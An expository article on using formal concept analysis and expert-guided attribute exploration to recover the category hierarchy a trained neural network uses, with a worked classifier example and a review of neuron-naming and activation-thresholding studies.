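# Recovering the category hierarchy a trained model uses by putting yes-or-no questions to an expert

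## What is recovered, and whether the answers describe the world or the model

A trained model that sorts things into categories usually has some categories inside others. If an image classifier labels every picture of a "bird" as "winged" too, then its "bird" category is inside its "winged" category. In a neural network, these relations come from training rather than being written in by hand, so anyone who wants to know them has to recover them afterwards.

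One way to recover a model's category hierarchy is to ask an expert yes-or-no questions about whether everything with one set of properties also has another. The main method is attribute exploration, which comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that derives hierarchies of categories from tables of things and their properties. A program finds a question that is still open, the expert says yes or gives a counterexample, and this repeats until no questions are left. Mathematicians designed the method to draw out what people know about a subject. It is awkward to use on a model because an expert's answer can be true of the world but false of the model. Researchers have tested parts of the procedure separately and on varied material, but no published study seems to have taken a human expert through all of it on a modern neural network and then checked the result against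 the network's behaviour.

### A table with ten categories in it

Formal concept analysis starts from a table called a formal context. Its rows are objects, which can be anything someone wants to describe: pictures, words, kinds of input. Its columns are attributes, properties that an object either has or lacks, and a cross marks each attribute that an object has. The table below is invented. It describes a picture classifier with four labels and shows which of them the classifier gives to six kinds of picture. (It puts "flies" on anything in mid-air, hence the flying fish.)

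| Kind of picture | bird (b) | winged (w) | flies (f) | swims (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | × | × | |
| penguin | × | × | | × |
| bat | | × | × | |
| trout | | | | × |
| duck | × | × | × | × |
| flying fish | | | × | × |

Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme (2019), in *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis*, define two operations on such a table. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them share. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The sparrow and the duck share b, w and f, and no other row has all three, so {sparrow, duck} and {b, w, f} make a formal concept. The sparrow and the penguin share b and w, but the duck has both attributes too, so a concept with the attributes {b, w} must also include the duck.

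Intersecting rows is enough to find every formal concept, because each concept's label set is an intersection of the label sets of objects. The six rows give bwf, bws, wf, s, bwfs and fs. Intersecting sparrow with penguin adds bw, sparrow with flying fish adds f, penguin with bat adds w, and sparrow with trout adds the empty set. Further intersections produce only sets already on the list, so there are exactly ten concepts.

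| Shared labels | Kinds of picture | Next broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (none) | all six | |
| s | penguin, trout, duck, flying fish | ∅ |
| f | sparrow, bat, duck, flying fish | ∅ |
| w | sparrow, penguin, bat, duck | ∅ |
| fs | duck, flying fish | f and s |
| wf | sparrow, bat, duck | w and f |
| bw | sparrow, penguin, duck | w |
| bwf | sparrow, duck | bw and wf |
| bws | penguin, duck | bw and s |
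| bwfs | duck | bwf, bws and fs |

One concept lies below another when its objects are a subset of the other's, or equivalently, when it has all the other's labels and possibly more. The ten concepts, ordered this way from narrow to broad, form the concept lattice, which is what "category hierarchy" means in this method. Five of the ten have two or three next broader categories, whereas a tree would allow only one. For example, the category of ducks and flying fish is directly below both the things that fly and the things that swim. The ordering is a lattice because any two categories have a narrowest category containing both and a broadest category inside both. The broadest category inside both the winged things and the swimming things, for instance, is {penguin, duck}.

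The label set of that category is bws, although the two categories that met there were only w and s. The b is included because every row with w and s also has b. Such a regularity is called an implication and is written ws → b, meaning that every object with all the attributes on the left also has those on the right. In the notation above, A → B holds when A′ ⊆ B′. The table has a second implication, b → w, since sparrow, penguin and duck are all winged. The reverse, w → b, fails because the bat is a counterexample, an object that has every attribute on the left but lacks at least one on the right.

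These two implications determine the whole hierarchy. Four labels allow sixteen label sets. The rule b → w strikes out the four sets that contain b without w (b, bf, bs and bfs), and ws → b strikes out ws and wfs. The ten that remain are the ten in the table. This works in general: as Ganter and colleagues state, the attribute sets that respect all valid implications of a table are precisely the attribute sets of its concepts. Other implications hold in the example as well, such as bf → w and wfs → b, but they all follow from the same two. The pair is therefore the canonical basis of the table, the smallest set of implications from which all the valid ones follow. (Other names for it are the Duquenne-Guigues basis and the stem basis.)

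Rules are also more practical to ask about than categories. The number of categories, or formal concepts, can reach two to the power of the number of objects or attributes, whichever is smaller (Ignatov, 2017, *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*). With thirty labels and enough pictures, that can exceed a billion. An expert can't go through a list that long, but a short basis of rules, where one exists, fits on a page.

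Borchmann and Ganter (2015), in *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions*, point out that implications can classify attribute combinations only up to intersections. Their example contains a category bw, although no kind of picture has exactly the labels b and w, because those are the labels that sparrow and penguin share. Adding pictures with exactly those two labels would not change the implications or the lattice. The hierarchy therefore shows which categories contain which, but not whether anything belongs to a broad category without also belonging to one of the narrower categories within it.

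### A method made for people who know things

Formal concept analysis dates from 1982, when Rudolf Wille, a mathematician in Darmstadt, published the paper now reprinted as *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (2009). He wanted to reconnect lattice theory with general culture by interpreting it as concretely as possible, so that people outside the field could use it. His colleague Bernhard Ganter supplied the algorithms in a technical report that the *Formal Concept Analysis Homepage* dates to 1984. The report, reprinted as Ganter (2010), *Two Basic Algorithms in Concept Analysis*, gives one procedure that lists all concepts of a table and another that computes the canonical basis, which J.L. Guigues and V. Duquenne had recently discovered. With a small change, the basis procedure becomes interactive, and a user can stop it at each new implication to say whether the rule holds beyond the examples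 in the table. A chapter of lecture notes from the University of Kassel, *Attribute exploration*, classifies the result as knowledge acquisition and introduces it with the example of a computer hardware maker whose parts fit together only in some combinations. No list of the combinations exists, but someone at the firm knows which parts go together, and the questions elicit that knowledge. The theory was applied to neural networks late, and Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, still describe its uses in deep learning as sparse. They build a lattice from the labels of a dataset and train a network to learn the general attributes in its early layers and the specific ones deeper down, which imposes a hierarchy on the network, whereas exploration would recover one. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis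 for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, starts from a simple trained network and uses a method that needs no expert. He divides the network into cells, converts the cells into a three-dimensional table of bits and derives logic trees that, he reports, preserve the network's ability to classify.

### Whose categories the answers describe

The classical theory demands a lot of the expert. Borchmann (2012), in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration*, requires the expert to give a counterexample for every false implication, and no counterexample may contradict a true implication. Hanika and Zumbrägel (2017), in *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration*, note that the expert must therefore know every attribute and any possible object. Neither requirement specifies what the expert's knowledge is about. This didn't matter for triangles or computer parts, because the answers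 could only be about the triangles or parts themselves. The definition of a formal context also leaves the question open. A zoologist and a program that runs a classifier on pictures can both fill in the crosses for the same six animals, and their tables may differ.

Suppose a classifier has the labels "whale", "mammal" and "fish", and has learned to go by body shape, so that every picture it labels "whale" also gets "fish" and never "mammal". A zoologist asked whether whale → mammal holds would correctly say yes, but every picture labeled "whale" is a counterexample to that implication as a rule about the classifier. The implication whale → fish, which the zoologist would correctly reject, is true of the classifier. A hierarchy built from the zoologist's answers would therefore place whales under mammals, which is correct zoology but misdescribes the model. A more careful or knowledgeable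 expert would not fix this, because the answers were already correct.

That classifier is hypothetical, but researchers have documented similar mismatches. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviews nine papers that try to match what goes on inside neural networks with concepts people understand. One of the nine found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball when a network recognised basketball. It also identified calm, wavy and shiny water as separate concepts, where a person would have put all three under "ocean". The water example bears directly on hierarchies, but it is weaker evidence than the jerseys, because the method clusters pieces of images and does not show whether one cluster contains another unless someone tests for that.

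Holmberg and colleagues also found the literature ambiguous about whether it aims to understand the model or the domain the model covers. They add that this ambiguity is less noticeable when the model and the people examining it understand the material in much the same way. That second point seems to me more worrying for anyone questioning an expert.

When the expert and the model agree on nine questions out of ten, it is easy to mistake the expert's answers about the world for answers about the model, and the tenth answer, which is wrong about the model, goes into the hierarchy unnoticed.

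There are three ways to arrange the questioning, and they support different conclusions. In the one closest to the original method, the expert answers about the subject. This produces a hierarchy of the subject in the chosen vocabulary, as accurate as the expert's knowledge, but by itself it establishes nothing about any model. In the running example, an entomologist asked whether ws → b holds would say no and name the diving beetle, which has wings, flies and swims. The beetle adds a row wfs, which disproves the rule and expands the hierarchy from ten categories to twelve (ws and wfs are the new ones). This is correct for animals, but the classifier may label every winged thing in water "bird", including beetles, in which case its own hierarchy still has ten categories. The expert's hierarchy is still useful as a standard of comparison, because each of its rules can be tested on the model.

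The expert can instead answer about the model. Asked whether the classifier labels everything winged and swimming as a bird, the expert replies from the labels it has given, its known errors, and perhaps measurements of its inner workings. Formal concept analysis has been used before to map people's views of a subject rather than the subject itself. *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* (Wille, 2005) shows a lattice drawn from interviews with 48 young people about why some goods cost more than others. The youngest, aged 10 and 11, mentioned size and beauty, while production costs and supply and demand dominated among those aged 18 and 19. The lattice is a sound account of what the interviewees thought, even if economists would disagree with their reasons. Unlike the interviewees, an image classifier cannot explain itself, so the expert has to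 infer its categories from outside. The classical theory also requires answers that hold for "any possible object", and no one knows a large network that well. A "no" is solid when an actual picture backs it, but a "yes" is an informed judgement, and the expert is always at risk of answering about real animals instead of the classifier.

The model can also answer the questions, while the expert chooses the attributes and judges disputes. *Collaborative Hybrid Human AI Learning through Conceptual Exploration* (Ganter, Hanika and colleagues, 2024) allows for this in principle, since the expert in an exploration may be a human, an AI or a combination. For a classifier, answering means running it on pictures and reading off the labels. One picture labelled w and s but not b conclusively refutes ws → b, and no knowledge of zoology is needed. A "yes" is harder to establish because it covers every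 picture the classifier could ever receive, and a search can only fail to find an exception. Putting an AI in the expert's place does not guarantee answers about that AI. A language model that produces the sentence "whales are mammals" has given an answer about whales, and it might still group photographs of whales with photographs of fish.

### Why involve a person

A program can instantly read the two rules off a table of six rows and four labels, so there is no reason to ask a person. A person becomes useful when the table is only a sample, because a sample can mislead. The Kassel notes give an example with nine drawings of two equal squares, described by six attributes such as "overlap", "parallel" and "common vertex". The aim is to find out whether the drawings cover every possible position. They suggested that overlapping squares with a common vertex must also be parallel, but someone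 who knows geometry can see that this is false and draw the missing case. The exploration found two such omissions and ended with seven implications that hold for all of the infinitely many placements. A person who understands a classifier can similarly think of unusual pictures that no test set contains, though without the certainty that geometry allows.

Somebody also has to choose the attributes, and that choice determines what can be found. If the column "winged" is missing from the example, each of the eight possible combinations of the three remaining labels either occurs or is an intersection of combinations that occur. No implication then holds, so the hierarchy loses both of its informative rules, although the classifier is the same. In all nine papers that Holmberg and colleagues reviewed, people used their own knowledge to identify the concepts and give them meaning.

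A person has to settle disputes for a related reason. Suppose the classifier labels one photograph "bird" and nothing else, because the bird is asleep with its wings folded out of sight. Strictly, b → w is now false of the model, and the hierarchy gains an eleventh category with the single label b. This category contains the sleeping bird, sparrow, penguin and duck, and is no longer inside the category of winged things. Whether the model uses this category or made a mistake on one bad photograph depends on what the hierarchy is for, so running the classifier again can't settle the question.

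## Turning a model into a table of objects and attributes

The six-row table in the example already had its crosses filled in. Before the expert sees any questions about an actual network, someone has to decide what the rows and columns stand for and how strong a signal must be to get a cross.

If each row is a single picture, the model fills every cell by itself. If a row is a kind of picture, such as "sparrow", the analyst needs a rule for combining the labels of many pictures. A cross under "winged" could mean that the model gave that label to every sparrow photograph, or to 95 percent of them. One bad photograph removes the cross under the strict rule, but the lenient rule allows up to one sparrow photograph in twenty to contradict an implication that holds throughout the table.

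### What can serve as a column

The model's own output labels are the most direct choice of attributes. The table then records the model's behaviour without requiring a theory of the network's internals, and the expert already knows the words. But labels cover only the distinctions named in the training data, and many image classifiers assign exactly one label per picture. Then no picture has two labels, and the lattice is flat, with a category containing every picture at the top, one category per label below it and an empty category at the bottom. To get a hierarchy from such a classifier, the analyst has to use the scores it gives to all its labels and choose a threshold for counting a label as present.

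If the model accepts language, the analyst can give it the same prompt for every object ("Does the animal in this picture have wings?") and record the yes or no. Any attribute that can be put into a sentence can become a column, and the analyst doesn't need access to the model's internals. But the whale problem applies here too, because the reply may describe whales rather than the model. Replies can also change with the phrasing, so the wording must be identical for every object in a column.

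Columns can also come from inside the network. A picture gets a cross in a neuron's column if the neuron's activation is above some threshold. Such columns can capture distinctions the model has no label for, and the same mathematics applies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations through a large set of units, only a few of them active at once. It applies the operations A′ and B′ to regions of inputs and the neurons active throughout them, which again produces a concept lattice. However, these columns have no names. One human concept may involve several neurons, and a neuron may be involved in several concepts, so it makes little sense to ask an expert whether neuron 12 implies neuron 40.

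To build a detector, the analyst instead starts with a named attribute, such as "winged". The analyst collects pictures with and without wings, records a whole layer's activations for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest case, the detector is a direction in activation space and a threshold. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a formal context for language models this way. Each object, such as a word, is a point, and each attribute is a direction. An object has an attribute if their inner product exceeds a threshold. Detectors can find concepts that are spread over many neurons, and the expert understands the column headings. However, people choose the names and the training examples. A working detector for "winged" shows that the layer contains information about wings, but the network's output may not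 depend on that information.

Vemuri and colleagues fill in the table for their lattice from a dataset's annotations. This would be easier than any of the methods above, but the resulting hierarchy would be the annotators' rather than the model's.

### From activations to crosses

*Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022), later revised as *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, describes how to get from a network's neurons to the crosses in a table of objects and attributes. The method uses only the last hidden layer and builds two numerical tables with one column per neuron. In the "object view", the rows are pictures and the entries are activations. In the "class view", the rows are output classes and the entries are the weights that connect each class to each neuron. The network scores a picture for a class by multiplying the two rows entry by entry, summing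 the products and adding a constant. Pictures and classes can therefore share one space, in which a picture should lie near its class.

Next, each neuron n becomes two columns, n for activations above the cut and n̄ for activations at or below it. With the cut at zero, a picture with activations of 0.7 and −0.2 on two neurons gets crosses under n₁ and n̄₂. The n̄ column is included because implications can include only attributes that an object has, so a rule about an inactive neuron needs "inactive" as an attribute. Formal concept analysts call this kind of translation conceptual scaling.

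To find out how much of a network survives the translation, Hirth and Hanika assigned each picture to the class with the nearest row and counted how often this matched the network's own answer. They call the share of matches fidelity. They tested 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on 100,000 test images. With the original numbers and ordinary straight-line distance, 22 of the 24 reached at least 0.935, and the worst, MobileNetV1, reached 0.575. Cutting at zero had very uneven effects, as five of the networks show:

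| Network | Activation function | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity with crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNet B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

Sixteen of the networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, so their n̄ columns record only exact zeros. Twelve of these networks fell to 0.036 or lower. Hirth and Hanika attribute the failures to the missing negative values. All eight networks that use Swish, which lets small negative values through, did better. Even in the failures, every class had a distinct row of crosses. Checking that a yes-or-no table keeps the classes distinct is therefore not enough, because the table may still put nearly every picture in the wrong class.

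A controlled comparison used Fruits-360, a set of pictures of 131 types of fruit and vegetables, with one architecture trained ten times for every combination of four activation functions and six layer sizes, from 16 to 512 neurons. Tanh, whose values lie symmetrically between −1 and 1, worked best. Its yes-or-no tables matched the network on 94.3 percent of pictures with 16 neurons and on more than 97 percent at every larger size, while the averages for ReLU never exceeded 90 percent. Setting the cut at zero gave consistently better fidelity than setting it at means, at medians or by fitting curves to the data. Crosses can also be easier to work with than numbers. On five fruit networks, decision trees reached between 85.7 and 97.5 percent accuracy from the crosses and less than 2 percent from the numbers.

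High fidelity still guarantees little about a hierarchy, because a picture can get the right class even with several wrong crosses, while one wrong cross is enough to break an implication. The lattices were also far too big to inspect, with 126,487 to 134,100 concepts for 16 neurons and more than three million for 32. Leaving out the n̄ columns reduced the 16-neuron lattices to between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts. A program can compute implications without building the lattice, and the resulting hierarchy can later be compared with one obtained from an expert, but it can't be used to ask questions until the neurons have names. Hirth and Hanika related neurons to known colours and shapes of the fruits, but they matched only loosely. In one example, three neurons below the cut together indicated an orange fruit with a confidence of about 0.54, so the implication would be wrong almost half the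 time. Their definitions also assume a feed-forward network with a distinct last hidden layer, and they expect that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, would need a substantial extension.

Schmitt keeps the input values as they are and rounds the network's weights instead. His networks are tiny, with one layer of ReLU nodes, one output and a handful of attributes whose values lie between 0 and 1. Each input node stands for one combination of all the attributes, with each attribute either present or absent. An object with the values 0.8 and 0.1 on two attributes gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "the first without the second", and its values for all four combinations add up to 1. For each object, every ReLU node is either on or off, and this pattern determines the object's cell. The network is linear within a cell, so one weight per combination describes it completely there.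 Schmitt writes these weights as binary numbers, which gives a three-dimensional table of cells, combinations and binary digits. A triadic concept is a block of ones in this table that cannot be extended in any dimension without including a zero. He turns the combinations in each block into a logic tree, which can express "or", unlike a plain implication.

He tested the method on data describing 356 people by four attributes. Half of them had donated blood. A network with five ReLU nodes classified 74 percent of the people correctly, and so did the concepts derived from it with seven binary digits. Four concepts were enough to cover the five most important cells with an accuracy of at least 70 percent each. The method scales poorly because the number of input nodes doubles with each added attribute, from 16 for four attributes to more than a billion for thirty.

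### Names an expert can be asked about

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) look for neuron names automatically by concept induction, a logical search that takes positive and negative examples and returns a description that fits the positives and excludes the negatives. The descriptions come from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network they studied sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and they examined 64 neurons in its final dense layer. For each neuron, the positives were images that drove it to at least 80 percent of its highest activation, and the negatives were images that drove it to at most 20 percent. Human annotators had already labeled the objects in each image, and these labels linked the images to the hierarchy. For neuron 1, the search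 returned "cross_walk".

Fourteen neurons never fired. For the other 50, the search found names that fitted at least 96 percent of the examples. The team then searched Google Images for each name and ran the new pictures through the network. A name passed if at least 80 percent of its pictures activated the neuron, and only 20 of the 50 did. For neuron 1, 165 of 186 pictures (88.7 percent) activated it, compared with 28.9 percent of the pictures found with other names. "Paper_towels, jar" had fitted 99.9 percent of the examples for neuron 60, but none of its 87 new pictures activated the neuron. The team then used pictures held back from the first test to check whether activations were significantly higher for each of the 20 names' own pictures than for the rest. All except "building" passed. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) also reports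 neurons whose names failed such a significance test.

So a name that fits the original pictures almost perfectly may still be wrong, and an analyst should test it on new pictures before using it in a question. Even a confirmed name can make a poor column, because the 80 percent rule does not account for how often other pictures activate the neuron. The name "Lid, soap_dispenser" passed both tests for neuron 29. Of its own pictures, 99.2 percent activated the neuron, but so did 78.6 percent of the other pictures. A yes-or-no column for this name would have a cross in nearly every row, and almost every other attribute would come close to implying it.

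The names also reflect some knowledge of the world. In ordinary usage a skyscraper is a building, but pictures that activate the "skyscraper" neurons may not activate the "building" neuron. The exploration has to test this, so the analyst may take names from an existing hierarchy but not its ordering.

Dalal and colleagues also trained detectors that use all 64 activations. They tested 69 concepts, including names that had failed for single neurons, and the detectors were right on about 91.5 percent of test pictures on average. A concept may therefore be recoverable from a layer even if no single neuron stands for it.

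People can also supply the concepts by labelling parts of images. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for this called ConceptExtract. It cuts images into patches and arranges them on the screen so that patches with similar activations lie close together. A user who notices orange and black stripes marks a few patches that have them and a few that don't. The system trains a small detector on the network's activations and shows its results, and the user corrects it by labelling more patches, especially those it misclassified with high confidence. In the standard setting this took ten positive and ten negative patches in the first round and four of each in three further rounds. The resulting detectors were better than those trained on patches the program selected for labelling because its predictions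 for them were least certain.

How well a detector works also depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues trained detectors for "dogs" on two networks. One was a general image classifier, and about 90 percent of the 50 patches its detector ranked highest contained dogs. The other had learned only to separate lost cargo on a road from the road and the background, and its detector reached about 50 percent. They attribute the difference to what the networks represent, since the road network never had to tell one kind of obstacle from another. When a detector fails this way, the analyst has a reason to leave the column out, even if the expert considers "dog" an obvious category.

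### How much the cut matters

In the running example, suppose the classifier scores each kind of picture from 0 to 1 for "winged", flying fish score 0.4, and no other kind scores between 0.3 and 0.5. A cut at 0.5 gives the table already shown, while a cut at 0.3 adds a cross for flying fish under "winged" and changes their row from fs to wfs.

They are now winged and swimming without being birds, so ws → b fails. They were also the only flying things without wings, so f → w now holds. In the canonical basis, f → w replaces ws → b, while b → w remains. There are still ten concepts, because ws and wfs have replaced f and fs, so comparing only the sizes of the two lattices would miss the change. Only b → w and its consequences hold at both cuts, so an analyst who states any other rule from the example has to mention the cut.

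The analyst can also keep both cuts as separate columns, "at least slightly winged" for 0.3 and "clearly winged" for 0.5. The hierarchy then has twelve categories, and both of the competing rules hold in a more exact form. Whatever is clearly winged and swims is a bird, and whatever flies is at least slightly winged. The drawbacks are an extra column and a rule that is true by construction, since everything clearly winged is also at least slightly winged. The analyst should enter that rule in advance so that the expert doesn't have to confirm it.

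Real neurons can be just as sensitive. Dalal and colleagues measured how often neuron 43, named "central_reservation" after the strip that divides a highway, responded to pictures without one. When any activation counted, 85.0 percent of these pictures got a false cross. With the cutoff at 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's highest activation, the share fell to 58.0, 19.7 and 2.9 percent. A higher cutoff can also miss pictures that do contain the strip, so the lowest rate of false crosses does not by itself determine the best cutoff. Another option is to require several neurons to activate at once. A single "skyscraper" neuron responded to 54.9 percent of pictures without skyscrapers, but only 13.1 percent activated all four neurons associated with the concept. The share of skyscraper pictures that met the requirement also fell, from 99.4 to 80.6 percent.

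A threshold that works well for one set of pictures may also work poorly for another. With the threshold at 40 percent of its maximum activation, the crosswalk neuron responded wrongly to 1.5 percent of the Google pictures but to 9.8 percent of pictures from ADE20K, the dataset on which the network was trained to recognise scenes.

### Checking the columns before the first question

Missing columns can show up as identical rows. In the yes-or-no table for one of Hirth and Hanika's fruit networks, a type of cherry and a plum had the same crosses, and in another table two types of apple did. If the network gives them different labels, the table needs another column or a finer cut. The network's mistakes can also reveal missing columns. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who noticed that the road network sometimes missed cargo lying in the shadow of a tree, and who then trained a detector for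 "shadow". The network did perform worse on images with shadows, and adding artificial shadows to the training pictures raised the score for finding cargo from 50.6 to 53.1 percent. The same system showed that human faces mattered a great deal for the label "tench", a fish often photographed in somebody's hands, so a table whose columns described only fish would have missed an attribute that affected the label.

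Near-duplicate columns do harm in the opposite way, by adding categories that reflect only small disagreements between them. Suppose someone adds a column "has wings" to the original example, and it matches "winged" on every row except the duck, which gets no cross because its wings are folded. The ten categories become sixteen, one of them empty. Dalal and colleagues' results contain an obvious pair, "mountain and bushes" and "mountain and bush", both assigned to the same neuron with the same activation rates. Schmitt's blood-donation data has a less obvious one. The number of donations and the total volume of blood given measure almost the same thing, yet one of the two branches he singles out for their accuracy combines many donations with little blood, which hardly any donor could satisfy. To catch such pairs, the analyst can count the rows on which two columns differ and look at those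 objects. If the differences are noise, the analyst should remove one of the columns.

The last check is whether the expert's understanding of a word matches what the model responds to. The crosswalk pictures that left neuron 1 inactive were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. The neuron also responded to some road pictures without a crosswalk, perhaps because of other things on the road. An expert who sees only the heading "crosswalk" will answer questions about painted crossings. It is safer to show the expert pictures from both sides of the cut, without the heading, and ask what separates them. In the running example, the pictures with a cross under "flies" would include a fish above the waves, and the expert would probably suggest renaming the column "in mid-air".

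## Asking about implications one at a time

With the columns fixed, the expert can start answering questions. Even four labels allow 256 implications, because each side of the arrow can be any of sixteen label sets. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) note that the number of valid implications can be as large as 4 to the power of the number of attributes, which for thirty labels is more than a billion billion. The expert needs to be asked about very few of these. Some hold trivially, such as bw → b, some follow from rules the expert has already accepted, and some fail for an object already in the table. Attribute exploration handles the rest with questions chosen so that a few answers settle all of them.

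### How the program finds an open question

The program extends a label set A in two ways and compares the results. The first uses the table to find A″ (the operation ′ applied twice), which is the set of labels shared by all objects that have everything in A. A″ contains every label that could still follow from A, given the examples so far. The second starts with A and uses the list L of accepted rules, adding the conclusion of any rule whose premise is contained in the set until nothing changes. The result, L(A), contains only labels that certainly follow from A. If A″ contains a label that L(A) lacks, the implication A → A″ is open. *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* describes the whole method as a search for such gaps between A″ and L(A).

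Asking about every gap would still produce redundant questions. The method avoids them by asking only about certain premises, which are eventually narrowed to the pseudo-intents. A label set A is closed if A″ = A, and the closed sets are the label sets of the categories. A pseudo-intent is a set P that is not closed but contains Q″ for every pseudo-intent Q that is a proper subset of P. This definition is recursive, so it is applied to the smallest sets first. In the full table of six kinds of picture, the sets that are not closed are b, bf, bs, bfs, ws and wfs. All proper subsets of b and of ws are closed, so these two are pseudo-intents. The set bf is not, because it contains b but not w, and b″ = bw. The sets bs and bfs fail for the same reason, and wfs fails because it contains ws but not b. The canonical basis consists of the rules P → P″ for all pseudo-intents P, which here are b →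 w and ws → b.

The program doesn't have the full table at the start, so it has to find these premises as it goes. It visits label sets in lectic order, which works like counting in binary. With the labels in the order b, w, f, s, each set becomes a four-digit number with a 1 for every label it contains, so ∅ is 0000, s is 0001, f is 0010 and bwfs is 1111. A subset has a smaller number than the set that contains it, so the expert has settled every question about a set's subsets before the program reaches that set. The program skips any set that breaks an accepted rule.

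For each set A it visits, the program computes A″ from the current table. If A″ = A, it moves on. Otherwise it asks the expert whether A → A″ holds. If the expert says yes, the program adds the rule to the list and moves on. If the expert says no, they supply a counterexample, which becomes a new row, and the program recomputes A″ for the same set. The new A″ is smaller but may still be larger than A, in which case the program asks another question with the same premise. This repeated check is easy to overlook when programming the method. The short listing in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* moves on after a counterexample, and following it literally on the classifier would give bs → w and bf → w but not b → w.

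### Seven questions about the classifier

In this run, the expert answers questions about the model using a record of the labels the classifier gives to the six kinds of picture. The table starts with no objects, so no object in it lacks a label. Every label therefore counts as shared by all objects, and the first question is whether every picture gets all four labels.

| Set visited | Its closure so far | Question | Answer |
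|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | bwfs | ∅ → bwfs? | no: trout (s) |
| ∅ | s | ∅ → s? | no: bat (wf) |
| s | s | | |
| f | wf | f → w? | no: flying fish (fs) |
| fs | fs | | |
| w | wf | w → f? | no: penguin (bws) |
| ws | bws | ws → b? | yes |
| wf | wf | | |
| b | bws | b → ws? | no: sparrow (bwf) |
| b | bw | b → w? | yes |
| bw, bws, bwf, bwfs | unchanged | | |

After wf, the next set in the order would be wfs, but it contains w and s without b, which breaks the rule the expert has just accepted, so the program skips it and moves to b. The only bird in the table so far is the penguin, which swims, so the program asks whether all birds are winged and swim. The expert refutes this with the sparrow. Every bird in the table is still winged, so the program then asks whether all birds are winged. Once the expert has accepted this rule, b → w, the program also skips bs, bf and bfs. It visits twelve of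 the sixteen sets, which are the ten categories and the premises of the two accepted rules.

The duck never comes up as a counterexample because it has all four labels, and a counterexample must lack at least one. The five counterexamples produce the same ten label sets as the original six rows, except that bwfs, the category with all four labels, has no member yet. Exploration therefore can't establish whether the classifier ever gives all four labels to one picture, and an analyst who needs to know has to look for such a picture separately.

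If the expert thought of animals rather than the classifier at the fifth question and named the diving beetle, the run would still take seven questions. The result would no longer describe the classifier, and nothing in the procedure would show the error.

### Why nothing remains open

The Kassel notes, *Attribute exploration*, show that the program need not start again after a counterexample if the new object respects all rules accepted so far. The new row changes the table the earlier steps relied on, but the premises of those rules remain the first pseudo-intents of the enlarged table, in the same order. The sparrow, for example, is winged but doesn't swim, so it respects ws → b. If a later picture breaks an accepted rule, an earlier "yes" was wrong, and the argument no longer applies.

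When the program stops, every implication A → B over the chosen labels either follows from the accepted rules or is refuted by an object in the table of counterexamples. Applying the accepted rules to A until they add no more labels gives a set L(A). If L(A) contains all of B, then A → B follows from the rules. Otherwise, some label in B is missing from L(A). The program must have visited L(A), because the set respects all the rules. L(A) cannot be the premise of an accepted rule, because that rule would have enlarged it, so it must be closed in the table. Some object in the table therefore has every label in L(A) but lacks the missing one, and that object refutes A → B.

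In the example, the seven answers settle all 256 implications, of which 111 hold and 145 fail. There is no need to ask about fs → b, for instance, because the flying fish is a counterexample. The result covers only these four labels and depends on every answer being correct.

### Whether the number of questions is minimal

In their 2024 tutorial, Ganter and colleagues state that exploration provably needs the minimum number of questions. This is right for the accepted implications, since the canonical basis is the smallest possible. The expert has to say "yes" at least twice to establish the classifier's hierarchy. The number of "no" answers depends on the counterexamples.

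The run takes six questions instead of seven if the expert names the penguin first rather than the trout. The program then asks whether all pictures get bws, and the expert names the bat. It asks whether all pictures get w, and the expert names the flying fish. These three objects show that s, f, fs, w and wf are closed, so only three questions remain: ws → b, b → ws and b → w. Fewer than six questions would not be enough, because the label sets bwf, bws, wf and fs are not intersections of larger ones in the hierarchy and have to enter the table as rows. The trout's label set is the intersection of the penguin's and the flying fish's, so its row adds nothing to theirs.

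An expert can avoid wasted counterexamples by picking one label in the conclusion that doesn't follow, then naming an object that lacks it, chosen so that no other object lacking that label has all the same labels and more. Every counterexample chosen this way would have to be in the table anyway. People don't usually answer like this. In the run with the two squares, three of the eleven drawings in the final table could have been left out.

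In *Parallel Attribute Exploration*, Kriegel makes two stronger claims. The first is that no other algorithm can find a minimal basis with fewer questions to the same expert. His proof uses only the fact that the basis is minimal, which limits the number of "yes" answers but not the number of counterexamples. The second is that an expert he calls optimal has the fewest questions to answer. His standard example of such an expert refutes an implication with an object that has only the attributes in the premise and those that really follow from them. For the classifier, this expert would first give a picture without any labels, then a picture labelled only s, and the run would take eleven questions. Kriegel allows the program to skip the confirming question after such an answer, which reduces the count to nine. That is still three more than for the expert who began with the penguin, so the second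 claim can't be right as stated.

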